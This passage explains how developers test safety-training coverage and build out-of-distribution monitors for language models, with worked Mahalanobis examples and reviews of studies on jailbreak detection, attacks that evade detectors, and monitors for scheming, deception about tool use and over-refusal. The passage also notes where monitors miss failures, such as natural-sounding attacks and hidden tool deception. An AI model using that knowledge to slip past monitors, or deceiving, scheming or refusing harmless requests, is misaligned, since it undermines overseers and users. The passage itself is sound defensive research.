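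None of this shows how far trait training would extend refusal to requests in Swahili, encoded text or image coordinates. The language gaps described earlier give little reason to expect full coverage, and a model can't apply a principle to a request it doesn't understand.

### When to use principles, domain data or both

A developer can compare the two approaches by training two copies of a model on the same number of tokens and leaving some domains out of both training sets. For example, the developer could use the earlier model that answered 40% of harmful requests written as forms. One copy would train on harmful and harmless forms, and the other on spec documents and ordinary questions with reasoned answers, but no forms. The developer would then test both copies on harmful and harmless requests, written as new forms and in a format absent from both training sets, such as code to complete.

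| Copy trained on | Harmful forms answered | Harmful code requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | 5% | 32% |
| Principles, if they generalize | 8% | 9% |
| Principles, if they stop at a boundary | 36% | 30% |

The middle row would favor training on principles, because it does nearly as well on forms as training on the dedicated data and much better on the unfamiliar format. The last row would favor collecting data for each format. A mixed result, with forms at 20%, would favor using both. In every case, the copies must still answer the harmless versions.

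After training on principles, the developer can also use the map to check whether language, format or the model's own domains still predict which harmful requests the model answers. If failures are rare and spread evenly, dividing the data more finely won't help much. If they are concentrated in requests written as forms or in Tajik, the training hasn't fully generalized to those requests.

Most developers should probably train on principles first, then on the individual domains where gaps remain. That order could reduce the number of gaps before developers pay for data to fill them. Midtraining has reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed, which suggests that each remaining domain might also need fewer examples, although nobody appears to have tested this for languages or formats.

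The choice also depends on why the model fails. If it recognizes harm but answers anyway, training it to reason from a policy is a sensible first attempt. It probably still needs separate examples for new kinds of output and for languages in which it doesn't recognize harm. For languages, *How I Aligned Your Model* uses templates with slots for local groups, institutions and events, because translated examples keep their English-centric references.

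Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known jailbreak. For a broad failure, they prefer training data that differs from the test, so that the test still measures whether the improvement generalizes. A developer filling gaps in a coverage map can do the same by keeping a few domains permanently out of training and using them only for testing.

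## Detecting inputs outside the covered domains

Users will send inputs that safety training doesn't cover, however carefully a developer plans it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the fallback for these inputs. A detector compares each new input's hidden state with the hidden states of inputs that the training covers, and the system sends inputs whose states are far from those to a stricter check. This applies the idea behind the coverage formula to live traffic instead of a planned set of target inputs.

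An input's distance from the covered data only roughly indicates whether it is harmful, because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless and some harmful inputs can resemble the covered data. In one broad test, adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs raised the share of new kinds of failure that a monitor caught from 39% to 45%, but the monitor then also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

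### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction in hidden-state space alike. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a small step in a direction where covered inputs never vary can be more unusual than a large step elsewhere. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the new input's hidden state and *μ* is the average hidden state of the covered inputs. *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the covered inputs' hidden states, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together.

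Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, *a* and *b*. Among covered inputs, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

*d*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

| Input | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 2) | √8 = 2.8 | √(1.6 / 0.36) = 2.1 |
| B: (1, −1) | √2 = 1.4 | √(3.6 / 0.36) = 3.2 |

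B has a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, although A is more unusual by ordinary distance. Each of B's numbers is unremarkable alone, but covered inputs rarely combine a high first number with a low second one. A's numbers are both high, which is the usual pattern. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that if we fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the covered states, a larger Mahalanobis distance always means a lower probability. In this example, the fitted curve is about 16 times lower at B than at A.

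A real hidden state might have 4,096 numbers, which gives a covariance matrix of nearly 17 million entries. Estimating that many entries from a few thousand examples is unreliable, so researchers often simplify the matrix. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only the spread of each number and ignores correlations within a layer. In the example, this would give the ordinary distances again and miss B. The method partly compensates by measuring how the state changes from each layer to the next and combining the scores from all layers.

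Covered data includes both harmful and harmless requests, which tend to form separate groups. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures an input's distance to each group and uses the smaller one, so its detector flags an input only if it is far from both groups. The detector should not flag an ordinary harmful request in English, because existing safeguards already cover such requests.

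### Thresholds and false alarms

A developer sets the threshold by scoring a sample of covered prompts and picking a percentile of their scores. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the detector will flag about 1% of similar prompts.

Even at a 1% false alarm rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms. If users also send 500 harmful requests of an uncovered kind and the detector flags 45% of them, or 225, only about one flag in 45 is a real problem. At two minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags by hand would take about 340 hours, so most flags need an automatic check.

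A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful inputs, and it takes more data to set. With 2,000 calibration prompts, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of prompts depends on only the two highest scores.

The calibration prompts should also be separate from those used to fit the detector. Yang and colleagues set their threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data, then tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreak prompts and 954 ordinary ones. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply about 33 false alarms among the ordinary prompts, a rate of 3.5% instead of the intended 1%.

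The 96.8% also depends on a test set in which more than half the prompts were jailbreaks. With 500 jailbreaks among a million ordinary requests, just over 1% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its detection rate may be inflated too, because Yang and colleagues trained it to separate ordinary prompts from 17,176 other jailbreaks, so the ten attack types in the test were probably not entirely new.

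### Failures that training left out

A fair test of a detector requires inputs that are new to it. These are hard to find for commercial safety classifiers because their training data is vast. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models, which are separate classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception about tool use, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user.

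They then combined each guard model's score with a detector's:

combined score = guard score + *λ* × OOD score

They made *λ* as large as they could without lowering detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, in this case one trained on safe conversations.

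| Monitor | New kinds of failure flagged | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The guard model alone flagged 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations, so its detection rate fell by more than half on new kinds of failure. Adding the Mahalanobis distance recovered only 6 points of that loss on average, though it raised detection of jailbreaks from 46.3% to 64.7%. Even so, among Qwen2.5 models, the best combination of guard and detector built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard with no detector.

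Every method missed more than 80% of the insecure code and more than 80% of the deception about tools. In a conversation about a failed tool call, only a few words may be unusual, and averaging perplexity over the whole text hides them. Hidden states can also look familiar when the content is new, because a model may drop distinctions that didn't matter in its training. When Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, and the Mahalanobis distance improved detection of them less than it improved detection of failures farther from the line.

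More varied training data would be another way to prepare for unknown failures. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained separate guards on one added kind each and pooled everything those guards flagged. The guards with more varied training did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but the two approaches performed about the same on most kinds of failure. More varied training can therefore help with some failures that nobody listed, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

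In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that used many kinds of internal features and scoring rules on models trained to behave differently in certain situations. No detector worked across all the models and tasks, and they concluded that the technique needs further advances before high-stakes use.

### The burden on speakers of less common languages

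The Swahili result shows how much false alarm rates can differ across languages. The test used 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had machine-translated into Swahili, but the detector's reference data was in English. The threshold limited false alarms to 1% only for conversations like those in the reference data.

Suppose 2% of a million harmless daily requests are in Swahili and the rest are familiar. A detector with these rates would flag 19,680 of the 20,000 Swahili requests and 9,800 of the other 980,000. Swahili speakers would receive two-thirds of the flags, even though the overall false-alarm rate would be only 2.9%. Developers therefore need to report false alarms separately for each language, as they do with compliance.

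A flag on a Swahili message also doesn't mean the model is unsafe in Swahili, because the raw states for English and Swahili can be far apart even where refusal carries over, as in the earlier example.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing average detection of the seven failures. Twenty examples can have this much effect because English conversations hardly vary in the direction that separates them from Swahili. For example, if 10,000 English states have a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction and Swahili states lie 5 units away, their Mahalanobis distance is 50. Adding 20 Swahili states raises the standard deviation to about 0.24, which cuts the distance to about 20.

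However, this remedy also makes harmful Swahili requests less unusual, so the detector may stop flagging them even if the model still answers them. Feng and colleagues didn't test harmful Swahili conversations. Their 20 examples came from the same machine translation as the test, so natural Swahili might still cause more false alarms. For now, perplexity looks like a reasonable compromise because it gave most of the improvement in detection with far fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis distance.

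Some users get poor service even without a detector. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models often refused close to half of a set of harmless prompts, possibly because they reacted to alarming words instead of the meaning of the sentence. Languages differed more clearly in how often answers were off-target or incoherent, which was more common in African languages than in English. If a detector adds refusals, the same users could lose many of the useful answers they still get.

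### Measuring distance along the refusal direction

One way to ignore irrelevant differences is to measure only the part of the hidden state that concerns refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reduces each prompt to 15 numbers. It takes the hidden states of the prompt's last five tokens at three layers of Llama 3 8B and computes the cosine similarity of each state with the refusal direction at that layer. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from these 15 numbers to those of ordinary harmless prompts and to those of ordinary harmful prompts, and uses the smaller distance.

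The method needs no examples of jailbreaks. Ordinary prompts, harmful or not, had a median distance of 2.7, while 164 jailbreak prompts designed against an earlier detector had a median of 7.1. The method flagged all 164 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 81% at a rate of 1%. The test had only 200 ordinary prompts, so the 1% rate is based on two false alarms.

The method was also tested on nine other types of attack. It flagged every prompt from five of them, including encoded text and Zulu, but only 58% of prompts from a type that produces natural-sounding requests. Those prompts had states close to those of harmless prompts, so the harmful inputs looked familiar.

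The perfect score on Zulu is hard to interpret because Derya and Sunar didn't test harmless Zulu prompts. The detector may respond to something suspicious in the harmful requests, or it may flag anything in Zulu. Using 15 numbers instead of thousands should remove much of the difference between languages, but a test on harmless prompts would have to confirm that.

The detector was tested against attackers who knew its data, formula and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of harmful requests, compared with 53.4% for the attack on the earlier detector, and took 13 times as much computation. The two aims of such an attack conflict, because weakening the refusal signal enough to get an answer also makes the 15 numbers unlike those of a harmless prompt.

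This is encouraging, but it rests on one model and 100 requests, which puts the true rate at roughly 3% to 14%. Derya and Sunar also note that other researchers defeated Mahalanobis detectors based on raw hidden states, using more powerful access than the attackers in this test had. Derya and Sunar didn't test their own method against attackers with that access.

Raw hidden states remain a strong starting point for detecting failures that nobody is deliberately disguising. Derya and Sunar cite the MAAD benchmark, apparently an earlier version of Feng and colleagues' benchmark, in which Mahalanobis distance on hidden states was the best simple method overall across seven kinds of failure.

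### Following the states while the model answers

An input can look harmless even when the answer to it plainly isn't. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, therefore monitor the hidden states as the model writes. They use 8,000 harmless instructions and 10,000 malicious ones to fit two regions in the model's hidden-state space. For every new token, they compute

risk = distance from the harmless region − distance from the malicious region

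at eight layers, then average the results over the layers and recent tokens. If the risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a judge model whether the request and the partial answer are safe. The judge is the same model that is writing the answer. If it finds the text unsafe, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the risk score resets and the answer continues.

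Across 12 attack types and four open models, attacks succeeded 52–75% of the time without a defense and 2–10% with this one. For attacks in other languages, the rate fell from 21–38% to 1–3%. Encoded requests were harder to stop, with 10–19% still succeeding. Training a separate judge on examples of such attacks cut that to 4–10%.

The judge makes the false-alarm rate acceptable. When the system stopped every answer that crossed the threshold, it wrongly stopped an additional 18.4% of answers to harmless requests. With the judge, that figure was about 1%. On everyday instructions, the system called the judge 0.06 times per request, so the added delay averaged 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for a common guard model.

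When the system stops an answer partway, it has already generated some of the text. For most attacks, it intervened within about 18 to 33 tokens, but for the slowest type it took about 86. A service that displays text immediately might need to hold back the first part of each answer.

This risk score doesn't measure unfamiliarity, so an answer 50 units from both regions has a risk of zero even though it resembles nothing in the reference data. The method works best when an unusual request leads to an answer in a familiar form, such as plain English. Representational Contrastive Scoring, a detector for vision-language models that Derya and Sunar describe, makes a similar comparison on the input at a single layer. It reportedly does better than a method that models only harmless inputs, but it can also miss inputs that are far from both groups.

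Liu and colleagues didn't test attackers with full access to the model and the detector, and they describe this as an open problem. Their harmless test prompts also came from standard English collections, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for other languages.

### Responding to a flag

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open safety classifier trained on 46 languages and frames the decision about each prompt as a choice to allow, block, route or review it. Blocking is usually the worst response to a prompt flagged only because it is unfamiliar, though it is the easiest. In the Swahili example, it would deny service to almost every Swahili speaker. Blocking makes more sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, or in a service so narrow that unfamiliar requests have little legitimate use.

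When the model can read the input, a better first response is to translate or decode it and check it again. The system converts the input to plain text in a well-covered language, applies its usual refusal behavior to that version, and answers harmless requests in the user's own language. The decode-first results from Bin Safi support this. Translation is less reliable for the smallest languages, where it can change or destroy the meaning. A failed translation should lead to another kind of check, not an automatic refusal.

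A separate classifier can judge the original input, the answer or both, but it may have the same gaps as the model. *AfriGuard* (2026) finds that safety classifiers perform worse in African languages than in English, although small models trained for the task look like an efficient alternative to large general ones. The guard model from Feng and colleagues flagged no harmless Swahili, but that doesn't show whether it would recognize harmful Swahili. Checking the answer can help when the request is encoded, as it did in the experiment by Maskey and colleagues.

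A second check on flagged requests reduces false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful requests that the detector caught. Suppose the check blocks 5% of the harmless requests it receives and 80% of the harmful ones. The 29,480 false alarms in the Swahili example would then lead to 1,474 refusals, and most users whose harmless requests were flagged would notice only a short delay. If the detector also flagged 225 harmful requests, the system would block 180 of them.

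Logging flagged inputs for retraining gives no immediate protection, but it can later fill the gap in coverage. In simulations, Yang and colleagues updated a small guard model after each flagged jailbreak. It reached its best blocking rate for a new type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Meta's much larger Llama Guard. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85, so the updates apparently did little harm to its existing performance.

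But every flagged prompt in that simulation was harmful, and the guard learned to block them all. Real flags would be mostly false alarms, so updating the guard on them without checking which are harmful could teach it to block harmless requests. Zulu was one of the ten attack types, and the test again had no harmless Zulu prompts, so a guard that rejected every message in Zulu would have scored perfectly on that type. Two examples are probably enough for a guard to recognize a language or encoding, but not to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within it.

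Pairing each new harmful example with a harmless one in the same form avoids this. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same encodings, layouts and wording styles to both harmful and harmless prompts, so the form doesn't reveal the label. About 65% of its 1.26 million prompts are harmless. Some of these are close to a forbidden subject, such as questions about laboratory safety, and teach the classifier where the boundary lies. Others are everyday requests, which keep the classifier from treating anything unfamiliar or complex as unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* also puts every translation and reformatted version of a prompt in the same data split, so the test set never includes a variant of a training example.

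A developer can handle a newly flagged language in the same way. Native speakers label a sample of the logged messages as harmful or harmless and write a matching message of the other kind where one is missing. The developer trains the model on some of these pairs and uses the rest to test for compliance with harmful requests and for unnecessary refusals. Until the model passes both tests, the language should stay out of the detector's reference data so that messages in it still get the second check.
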